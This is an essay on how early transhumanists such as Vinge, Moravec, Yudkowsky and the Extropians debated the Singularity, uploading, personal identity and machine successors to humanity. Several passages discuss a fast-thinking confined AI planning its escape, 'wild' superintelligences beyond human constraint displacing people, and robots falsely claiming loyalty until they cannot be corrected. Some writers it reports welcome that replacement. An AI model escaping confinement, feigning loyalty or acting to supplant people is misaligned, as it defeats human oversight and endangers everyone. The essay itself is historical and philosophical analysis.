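# Singularity scenarios with no human survivors: how early transhumanists told malignant outcomes from benign ones

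## The early transhumanist debate about the Singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people would find events much harder to foresee. In the 1990s and 2000s the idea became popular in a small movement of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many of them expected to live to see the Singularity, and they argued at length about what would happen to humanity when it came.

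Some of the futures that early transhumanists described contain no living humans. They regarded some of these as the worst possible outcome and others as a success, or at least a decent inheritance. They must therefore have judged these futures by something other than human survival.

### The Extropians and their successors

The transhumanist movement grew out of scattered groups that each focused on a single subject, such as life extension, space colonies or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in much of what followed, dates their first common meeting place to 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* (*A History of Transhumanist Thought*, 2005). The title was a new word for a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More used it for qualities that included intelligence,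 vitality, diversity and growth. In 1992 the two men founded the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences and an email list.

The mailing list mattered most. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and regulars such as the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg tried out arguments there years before they appeared in journals. Bostrom admits that the quality of the posts varied widely, but he thinks the best were more advanced than anything then in print. Much of the evidence for what early transhumanists believed is therefore email, which is weaker evidence than a considered paper because a post shows what its author was prepared to say in an argument that week.

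The Extropians' principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described them less flatteringly, as a California-centred band of computer enthusiasts who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the group's own account of itself, to which Hibbert, Eder and colleagues contributed, praises evolution by variation and selection and holds that progress requires selection. The passage is about politics, where selection meant letting people and ideas fail, but readers who admired selection in general had less reason than most to be shocked at the thought of something better replacing *Homo sapiens*.

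In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and hoped universities might take it seriously. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its founding FAQ, and the association launched a scholarly journal. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in over 100 countries. Its members never agreed on the Singularity. Some thought it likely, while others did not expect artificial intelligence to bring very sudden change.

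### Good's intelligence explosion

The term "singularity" is older than the transhumanist movement. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism in 1965, and Bostrom credits him with the first clear statement of the singularity hypothesis.

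Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including better versions of itself. Those machines would be even better designers, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

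Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the keenest advocates of the Singularity on the Extropians list, illustrated the loop with arithmetic. Suppose a team of human-level machines needs two years to double the speed of computers. Once it runs on the faster computers, the team needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

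Nobody expected infinite speed, and Yudkowsky offered the sum only to illustrate positive feedback. But the argument can fail because the calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before. If each took twice as much, the extra speed would only offset the extra difficulty, and doublings would continue to occur every two years. Hanson raised a version of this objection, arguing that designers use up the easy improvements first. Good's definition establishes that a machine could improve on human designs, but not how quickly the next improvement would follow, which is an empirical question.

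### Vinge's argument

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

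Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are awake and smarter than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

The first three depend on computer hardware, and he based his dates on its steady improvement. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

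He expected a break with the past because of an analogy about speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test each variation on living bodies. Humans can imagine what would happen instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster than humans would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from other animals.

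Vinge distinguished two grades of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He argued that even this would defeat Eric Drexler's proposal to confine such minds and examine their results safely. A captive that thinks a million times faster than its keepers has about 2,700 years to plan its escape for every day that passes outside. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge illustrated it with a dog's mind, which may gain no human insight from a thousand years of dog life, however fast it runs. He thought the strong form was a better guide to the world after the Singularity, but harder to picture.

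Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Both arguments assume that competitors cannot make binding agreements with each other, but Vinge gave little support for this.

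Vinge was less certain that superhuman intelligence was possible. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority were right, Vinge said, hardware progress would level off, no superhuman intelligence would emerge, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

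In the summary that opens the version of his talk titled *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicts that humans will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly after. He then asks whether events can be guided "so that we may survive", a question that only makes sense if humans can outlive the human era. For Vinge, that era is the period in which humans are the most intelligent beings and set the course of events. He counted physical extinction as one possibility among several.

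He hoped the third route, "intelligence amplification", would be gentler. It seemed easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Amplification would also let people take part in the change. But he was not convinced that it was safer. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

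### Uploads, nanotechnology and the speed of the change

Two further technologies recur in the debate. The first is uploading, which means copying the functional structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Bostrom describes three stages. First, someone scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices. Next, they reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, they run the result on a powerful computer. If it works, a mind with the original's memories and personality exists as software and can control a robot body or live in a virtual world.

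Extropians also imagined a gradual method, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time while the person stays awake. This avoids both a break in consciousness and a duplicate of the person. The Extropian FAQ prefers "uploading" to the older term "downloading", which Moravec used, on the grounds that nobody would willingly move into hardware less capable than a brain. An uploaded mind might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological one. Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be the same person.

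Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing with atomic precision. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book on the subject, describes assemblers, machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. According to Hibbert and colleagues, Extropians hoped nanotechnology would bring computers millions of times denser and faster, robots that repair individual cells, and desktop factories that can make almost anything, including copies of themselves within hours. The same factories could also make vast numbers of weapons. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley held that Drexler's assemblers were impossible, while Bostrom in 2005 saw no significant flaw in Drexler's published reasoning. In Singularity scenarios, nanotechnology lets a mind that exists only in a computer quickly rearrange the physical world, including human bodies.

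The FAQ defines posthumans as the many possible life-forms that will have evolved from present-day humans and have much greater abilities. Vinge's "Posthuman era" is looser, since machines that were never human could fill it. Writers in the period moved between the two senses without much warning, so the claim that the future belongs to posthumans leaves open whether anyone alive today will reach it.

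In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman intelligence takes between hours and months; in a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades. Vinge thought a hard takeoff more likely but hoped for a soft one, which he considered much safer. In August 1999, a newcomer to the Extropians list asked what others meant by "surviving" the Singularity. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, answered that it meant getting through a period of great turmoil, perhaps too much for humans. Yudkowsky called this untrue. Given a worldwide network, the code for a self-improving AI and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, he replied in *Re: Singularity?* (1999), "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". In Leitl's scenario, people might still upload or otherwise enhance themselves during the transition, but in Yudkowsky's they would have no time to act.

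### The symposium of 1998

By the late 1990s Hanson had grown impatient with conversations about the Singularity that were too broad to examine any one idea closely. To focus the discussion, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept, as Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Those invited included Good, Drexler, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson.

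None of those five took part. The thirteen who did were the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the science writer Damien Broderick, and Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. All but a few came from the Extropian milieu, so the symposium is a better record of that milieu than of scientific opinion at the time. Vinge answered each of them, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

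Critics objected most often to Vinge's claim that humans could not know what superhuman minds would be like. When pressed, he reduced his position to two statements, that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress that followed would be harder for humans to understand than any before it. Beyond that, he said, the idea did not determine what form the posthuman world would take. Hanson gave up with some irritation. He had thought Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but it now seemed to him to amount to the claim that superhumans would bring big changes.

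Vinge's concession matters more to a debate about who survives than it did for Hanson's purposes. A Singularity in this reduced sense is compatible with both human immortality and human extinction, and Vinge acknowledged that it did not rule out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who wanted to call the event good or bad therefore needed a separate standard for judging it.

### Mourned and welcomed

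Moravec is the clearest case of someone who welcomed a world without humans. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicts a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has swept away the human race and humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. He wrote that this is "not oblivion". According to the abstract of his 1995 paper *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or outgrown its inherited limits and transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. Both descriptions are of the same outcome, and neither presents it as a loss. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with the passage from *Mind Children*, and its subtitle calls the enterprise a "project to make human beings extinct".

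The same division existed within the transhumanist movement. In October 2000 Andrew Lias told the Extropians list that the approaching Singularity terrified him and that he would probably lobby to delay it if he saw a safe way. He most wanted humanity to avoid a "non-continuitive extinction", in which "we simply cease, rather than transcending to something more intelligent and capable". Lias therefore recognised two ways the human species could end and considered only one of them a disaster. His distinction depends on what counts as "transcending", but he did not say what must carry over from humans to their successors for an ending to qualify.

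Leitl, who preserved Lias's words by quoting them, was also an early user of the adjective "malignant". He reckoned that he would reach the end of his life expectancy in about sixty years anyway. "If the Singularity turns out malignant, I can only die once," he wrote in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (2000), whereas a softer one would give him a real chance of immortality. He was weighing his own prospects and used the word in passing, without defining it. In the thread *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?* (1998), he had doubted that anyone could engineer the Singularity "to make it more benign".

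Others on the list used different terms. A July 1998 message, preserved in Clemmensen (1998), *Re: The Singularity*, states that nobody has grounds to predict whether a superintelligence will be "inimical, benevolent or indifferent" to humans. Enthusiasts often wrote just "Singularity" when they meant a good one, and the contrast between positive and negative Singularities became familiar only later. Earlier uses of "malignant" may well exist. A comment under the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that the site hosting the list's archive had blocked search engines, and that the archive goes back to 1996, which leaves out the list's first years.

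The people who debated the Singularity never settled on the term "malignant Singularity." It works as a descriptive label for a future without human survivors that those judging it consider a catastrophe. A "benign" Singularity may leave just as few unmodified humans, but those judging it accept it as a good continuation of humanity. Both terms express a judgment without giving the reasons for it, and Moravec and Lias would have given different reasons.

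## What it means for no humans to survive

The phrase "no human survivors" covers at least four outcomes. A machine or a weapon might kill everyone. Machines might displace people, who then dwindle over generations without any killing. Genetic engineering or implants might change everyone so much that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*. Or biological humans might disappear while their uploads carry on. No living *Homo sapiens* would remain in any of these cases, but the cases differ in what has ended.

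### Four endings

Something that kills everyone ends human bodies, individual persons and the species together. Whether intelligence also ends depends on the cause. Mindless self-copying nanomachines would leave a dead planet, whereas a superintelligent machine would still be there afterwards.

It is harder to say whether the human lineage has ended. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden distinguishes narrow descendants, who come from sexual reproduction, from wide descendants, which come from any process of copying or manufacture that starts with humans, their technology or an earlier wide descendant. By this definition, an AI that wipes out humanity is a wide descendant of humanity, so the wide lineage continues. Anyone who counts an unbroken lineage in an outcome's favour therefore needs a stricter criterion than wide descent.

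When a displaced species dwindles, everyone dies of the same causes as people do now, and the species ends because people have too few children. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that a population can become too small to maintain its genetic diversity, and that this threshold may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. Humanity's extinction could therefore become unavoidable while thousands of people were still alive.

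If everyone changes, the human species can end without anyone dying. The children of modified parents would still be narrow descendants, and there need not be a clear last human, since taxonomists would disagree about how to classify some generations. In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989) saw little merit in this route. A genetically engineered superhuman would still be made of protein and think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, so he called it "just a second-rate kind of robot". He preferred uploading, in which the body, the biological species and narrow descent end, but wide descent and intelligence continue. Whether the persons also continue is disputed.

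Torres, a critic of transhumanism, also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view object only to the process, so they would find nothing bad in the result if everyone freely chose to have no children. People who hold a further-loss view also count as a loss whatever extinction prevents. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing wrong with celibacy.

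Torres places transhumanism among the further-loss views, because extinction would rule out the posthuman future that transhumanists want. This partly explains how the same people could dread extinction but not mind the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. If the loss they fear is that of a posthuman future, nothing is lost when everyone becomes posthuman. Torres also points out that if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, some further-loss views become arguments for extinction.

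### The pattern view of identity

Most transhumanists who thought people could survive as uploads relied on some form of the pattern view, on which a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, argued for this view with an imaginary operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, maps a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface and writes a program that models the clump. The program runs on a computer beside her and receives the same inputs as the neurons. She can switch between the clump and the program as often as she likes by pressing a button. Once she is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. Eventually the skull is empty. In *After Life*'s retelling, the abandoned body "goes into spasms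 and dies", and a moment later the patient opens her eyes in a new one.

The argument behind the story has five steps, although Moravec did not number them:

1. What a clump of neurons contributes to a mind is the way it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.
2. A program can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.
3. Exchanging one clump for such a program therefore leaves the person alive and unchanged.
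4. If no single exchange ends the person, the whole series does not end her either.
5. At the end of the series none of her original brain remains, so she never was that particular matter. She is the pattern and the process that it carried.

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) defends the second step. Small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, have limited internal states and limited ways of affecting one another. Physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and brain states are stable under small disturbances. A good enough model of each unit should therefore exist, though it may be hard to find.

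The first and third steps are weaker than they seem in the story, because the patient's button cannot test them. If the program sends the right signals to the rest of her brain, she will say that she feels no different, even if part of her experience has gone missing. The test confirms that her behaviour is the same, but to conclude that her mind is the same, a reader must already accept that signals are all that neurons contribute.

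A critic can also reject the fourth step. Someone who thinks a person lasts only as long as enough of her brain does will agree that she survives losing one clump but deny that she survives losing them all. This critic cannot say which exchange killed her, but that doesn't show that she survived, just as a man can go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair made him bald.

Moravec then dropped the gradual method as inessential, writing that a single scan of the whole brain would do just as well because "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original". He also proposed a portable computer, worn perhaps like a pair of glasses, that watches its owner for years, learns to imitate her and takes over her life when she dies. This stretches the view a long way, because the surgeon copied how the brain works, while the glasses mainly copy how a person acts, as an excellent impersonator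 does. Nick Bostrom (1998) was more careful when drafting the transhumanists' FAQ on the Extropians list. He wrote that people who think their essence is information, meaning their memories, values, attitudes and emotions, might regard their identity as preserved, but he left readers to decide whether they thought so.

### Copies and originals

The oldest objection to uploading is that a copy is not the original. Moravec himself put it in the voice of an objector who calls the copy "a self-deluded imposter" and finds no comfort in its enjoying the universe under his name. He also gave the objector a good argument, based on a machine that scans a traveller, takes her apart atom by atom and sends the description to a distant receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If nobody turns the receiver on, the traveller is plainly dead. But the same thing happens to her in the transmitting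 booth whether or not the receiver is on, so it seems that the machine always kills its passengers and that a working receiver merely hides the fact.

He replied that the pattern travels from the dissolving body, through the beam, and into new matter without ever being destroyed. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which passes from his brain through a keyboard into thousands of printed books and remains the same message throughout.

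Jonah Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a concrete particular, like a single printed copy. A person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity assume that minds are concrete, so if he is right, anyone who accepts uploading must reject them.

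Moravec had come close to accepting this consequence in 1986. He said that his position had "clear dualistic implications" and located the soul in mathematical equivalence. He also wondered whether a person's future experiences might be implicit in the description of her, so that she would feel them even if no machine ever ran it, but said he was not prepared to take the thought further. He had good reason to stop there, because if people exist as mathematics whether or not anything runs them, then killing everyone on Earth destroys nobody. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the view need the other half of his formula, the process, which has to be running somewhere.

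A second objection is that two receivers could pick up the same transmission, so that a woman appears in each booth. If the traveller is the same person as each of these women, then the two women are the same person. But they are not, since one can be asleep while the other eats lunch.

Moravec answered that both are the traveller at the instant of arrival and become two people as their experiences diverge. In his view, nothing would be lost by destroying one immediately, because the other could still do everything the traveller might have done, but destroying one after a year would be murder. This is consistent, but it changes the subject from identity to loss. How much loss counts as a death is then a matter of degree, and he compared drawing the line to deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

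Max More worked on the problem as a philosopher in *The Diachronic Self* (2014), his 1995 doctoral dissertation, which he later posted online. It builds on the theory of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who holds that a person's survival consists in psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. He adds that continuity amounts to identity only if it has the right kind of cause and no second person is continuous with the original. The second condition settles the case of the two booths by stipulation, since it implies that the traveller is neither woman.

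*The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014) compares this with a case from Robert Nozick. Surgeons transplant half of an ill man's brain into a new body, but the old body, which should have died at once, lingers for an hour or a week. Had it died promptly, the man would have survived in the new body. Nozick thought it unfair that the man should be "doomed by an echo of his former self". He proposed instead that a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than any rival does, so the man might pass to the new body when the old one dies. But then whether you are alive can depend on what is happening in another room, which is what seemed absurd about the matter transmitter.

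More concluded that the cause need not be normal, direct or even reliable, as long as the earlier person plays some causal part in producing the later one. By that standard, people survive both the transmitter and a destructive brain scan.

Some transhumanists were stricter. *Substrate Independence 101*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, objects to sending minds as signals because all causal interaction among the parts of the mind would have to stop during transmission, which would be equivalent to temporary brain death. Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, replies that identity does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness. Doctors already treat patients whose stream of consciousness should by all accounts have broken, and people still treat them as the same persons. This reply fits ordinary practice but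 is weaker as an answer about scanning, because those patients woke up with the same brain.

### "Death forward"

The surgeon's patient loses only her matter, but the Singularity seemed likely to change minds as well. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Alexander Chislenko expected a fast succession of transformations that would destroy or invalidate most of the things people identify with. He wrote that modifying a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every step is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". He regarded it as a subjective problem with a subjective solution, which was to drop "the outdated concept of static identity" and think of oneself as a process.

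A simple calculation illustrates his worry. Suppose a woman who never ages replaces one per cent of her remaining original characteristics each year with new ones she prefers. After a century she still has about 37 per cent of the originals, and after a thousand years she has 0.004 per cent. Almost nothing of her is left, even though Parfit's chain of continuity never comes close to breaking.

Whether thinking of herself as a process would console her depends on what she minded losing. If she minded only that she would change, Chislenko's advice works, because it removes her wish to stay the same. People already take this attitude to childhood, and few adults mourn its end as a death.

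But a process can end, as a fire does when it goes out, or continue in a way that nobody would call survival, as a body does when it goes on changing for years in its grave. To say that someone lives on as a process, one has to say which features of the process must continue, and those will be the memories, attachments and projects that she identified with. More's first chapter compares three later selves who each keep half of an earlier self's characteristics. One has gained nothing, another has gained about as much as was lost, and the third has gained so much that the old half is now a tiny part of the whole. The three are equal by a simple measure of psychological connection, but More expects nearly everyone to prefer growth to replacement, and replacement to plain decline. "Death forward" is a fair name for his cases of growth, but describing a person as a process does not make the case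 of decline any better.

If people apply the advice without limit, it also offers the same consolation for an education as for a massacre, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Moravec wrote that "all development can be interpreted as incremental death and new birth" and that personal death differs from inevitable change only in being abrupt. He concluded that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with copies of ourselves. In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, James Hughes (2013) traces doubts about a lasting self back to Hume and says that transhumanism has yet to grapple with them.

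Chislenko removed one loss, that of a fixed form, but only redescribed the others. His remedy changes the person who would have grieved and leaves the event the same. That may be enough for someone who chooses the change, but it doesn't help a person who refuses it and whose process someone else stops.

### Vinge's bad posthuman era

In 1993, Vernor Vinge asked how bad the posthuman era could be if nobody can prevent or confine the Singularity, and answered, "Well . . . pretty bad." He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and repeated Eric Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But he added that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and described a world in which something human survives and is worse off for it.

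Vinge was thinking of the range of ways people treat animals. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as controllers inside machines or as lower functions inside larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike but so single-mindedly dedicated to their task that in our time they would be put in a mental hospital. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

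This passage is awkward for anyone who judges the future by whether human minds persist in it. In Vinge's bad case they do persist, in a sense, and that is what makes it bad. On an equivalence view like the one Torres describes, a painless extinction that everyone agreed to would be far better.

Vinge's best case is hardly more reassuring. Humans become their own successors, those who decline to change are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. But a mind that never grows would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that does grow may eventually feel little for the person it used to be. Minds also exchange, copy and merge pieces of themselves. Vinge admitted that from one angle this was "a lot like the worst-case scenario". Moravec foresaw much the same thing and did not seem to mind. He expected people's memories to spread through the population until most of what anyone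 remembered had happened to somebody else.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil. His examples don't fully support this. A mind trimmed to process signals and a mind that merges with its friends both lack a fixed boundary, but somebody else trimmed the first one for their own purposes. Vinge evidently saw a difference too, since he described the first case as his fear and the second as his "most extravagant hopes".

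### One uploading, four ways

One case can show how far these ideas agree. Suppose technicians scan every human brain in a way that destroys it, leaving no biological humans. This could happen in four ways. Everyone might choose it freely. Everyone might agree to it because people with biological brains can no longer earn a living in competition with uploads. Someone might force it on everyone. Or someone might scan and kill everyone and never run the scans.

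There are three possible tests: whether the people who were alive the day before are still alive (survival), whether they agreed to what happened (consent), and whether an unbroken process connects each earlier person with a later one (continuity). Andrew Lias had hoped for roughly this kind of continuity.

| How it happens | Survival | Consent | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By free choice | Benign if persons are patterns, malignant if they are bodies | Benign if people understood the procedure | Disputed, because scanning interrupts the mind |
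| Under economic pressure | As for free choice | Disputed | As for free choice |
| By force | As for free choice | Malignant | As for free choice |
| Scanned, killed and never run | Malignant, unless an unrun scan counts as a person | Malignant | Malignant |

The first three cases are the same if judged only by survival or continuity, because neither test depends on why people went into the scanner. Someone who holds the pattern view and cares only about survival has no objection to the technicians who used force. The continuity test depends on the method. Max More would accept the scan, since the old brain causes the new mind. *Substrate Independence 101* would reject it because of the pause. If the technicians had replaced neurons clump by clump, as Moravec's surgeon does, that objection would disappear in both the forced and voluntary cases.

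Consent separates the forced case from the voluntary one, but it gives no clear answer when people agree under pressure. If someone signs because the alternative is destitution, a strict libertarian could accept the bargain because it involved no force, while others would say that nobody agrees freely to the only way of staying alive. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, expected the same kind of pressure to continue after uploading, as people traded away the human parts of their minds to keep up with AIs. A world with no one in it would also pass the consent test if everyone had willingly agreed to a scan that nobody would ever run, for the same reason that an equivalence view allows universal childlessness.

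The scans that nobody runs do worst on all three tests, though Moravec's statements about such a case conflict. He wrote that people are not dead until the last copy is erased, which would make the unrun scans survivors. He also wrote that a person is preserved if the process is preserved, and no process is running here. He thought a spare copy prevents any loss because everything the person might have done remains possible. That is still true while the scans exist, since someone could start them. If nobody ever does, then everyone has died, though their deaths have no identifiable date.

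If the pattern view is false, the people uploaded die in both the forced and voluntary cases. The technicians who used force would have committed a massacre rather than something more like a mass abduction. The volunteers would have died in a procedure they had expected to survive. Their uploads would remember signing the forms and would report that the procedure had worked, whether or not the pattern view was true.

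## Machine descendants as heirs

Moravec also had an argument for welcoming machines that doesn't depend on the pattern view, because it doesn't require anyone now alive to be transferred into one. It requires only that the machines be humanity's descendants. People have always died and left the world to their children, and few regard that as a catastrophe.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec made the argument in *Mind Children* (1988), in talks during the mid-1990s, and again in *Robot* (1999). His synopsis of the later book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, contains the shortest version. Robots will take over humanity's essential roles, and "rather quickly, they could displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it alarmed many others, because he considered the machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage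 and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines will surpass people at everything and take their place.
2. The machines will be products of human culture, and therefore humanity's offspring.
3. Good parents accept that their children will succeed them.
4. The disappearance of biological humans therefore need not be a tragedy.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec explains how machines could inherit human culture. Humans evolved from organisms that owed almost everything to their genes, but they now also rely on a growing store of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. People still have to maintain that store, though machines do more of the work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

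### Whether machines will replace people

Moravec based his forecast on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* he compares it with computer vision programs and estimates that its work takes about a billion computations per second. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand of the supercomputers of the day, or a million personal computers. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, which is a millionfold in forty, so one personal computer should match a brain after about forty years. He expected robots to reach that level in four generations.

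| Period | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary buildings |
| 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Primate | Trying out actions in a simulation first |
| 2030–2040 | 30 trillion | Human | Reasoning about the simulation |

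These figures measure hardware, and a fast computer still needs a program. Moravec thought roboticists could add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them, while the AI industry perfected reasoning separately. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, he admits that in the 1970s he had wrongly expected human equivalence by the mid-1980s.

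A machine can surpass people without replacing them, as when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and people went on playing chess. To explain how surpassing could lead to replacement, Moravec turned to natural history in a passage of *Robot* that the computer scientist Bill Joy quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). When the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots, perhaps for a long while, and he planned for humanity to retire comfortably in the meantime.

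Unlike the marsupials, humans would have a say at first, because they would own the robot companies and could vote on the rules. They would have to lose that control before the comparison applied. The comparison also gives no reason to welcome the winner. Slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems made the northern mammals better competitors. Eric Drexler, in lines that Joy also quotes, writes that "grey goo", the runaway nanomachines that might consume all life, could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

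### Whether they would take after us

David Roden's category of wide descendants would include even grey goo, since it too would be a product of human culture. Being a descendant in that sense is therefore not a strong reason to welcome a successor. Children usually also resemble their parents, and Moravec claimed that machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values".

His own account of the later stages makes this hard to believe. Moravec distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint. He thought the wild ones would inherit the future, not the machines that people had taught to care for them. In the version he gave Platt, the wild ones appear when a company goes out of business and leaves its research division running unsupervised in space.

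*Robots Inherit Human Minds* describes how the wild machines' moral code would evolve by natural selection. Each machine might keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes. A former company would start with something like corporate law, and a former human with ordinary decency. Occasionally a machine would change its constitution slightly or adopt part of another's. The more effective versions would spread, and the worst would die out.

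Moravec expected decency to last because it would benefit the machines. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred people, but a machine might remember the conduct of billions, so cheats would struggle to find partners. This is a reasonable argument for honesty among machines that need one another, but not for decency towards anyone who has nothing to trade. In the same talk, Moravec expects machines that fall behind their neighbours to be eaten, along with humans who leave Earth too late. Selection would preserve whichever human values helped a machine compete. Humour or a love of music could disappear within a few redesigns if it did not help. According to Platt, some of Moravec's critics did complain that his future lacked art and culture.

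In his comment for Robin Hanson's 1998 symposium, David Brin asked whether people could design artificial beings to think of themselves as human, if such beings were going to replace organic humans. He left the question open. Descent alone would not guarantee that machines identified with humanity, since a child may know nothing about its ancestors or not care about them. A machine that thought of itself as human would presumably regard human history as its own and feel some duty to continue what people had begun.

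It would be hard to check that the design had worked. Moravec told Platt that people would one day buy robots that claim to be conscious and have their owners' interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed". A manufacturer could just as easily program a robot to call itself human. To learn whether the claim meant anything, people would have to see how the robot behaved when loyalty to humanity went against its own interests, and by then they might be unable to correct it.

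### What parents accept

Brin thought good parents want their children to be better, though he found it poignant to imagine descendants living almost like gods. Hal Finney, who had no such mixed feelings, asked in a January 2001 message to the Extropians list why people who accept that their children will outlive them should be horrified that their machines will too. He did not think it mattered much whether descendants were "meat or metal", and wrote that anyone who honours the offspring of the body and fears the offspring of the mind must love the one and hate the other.

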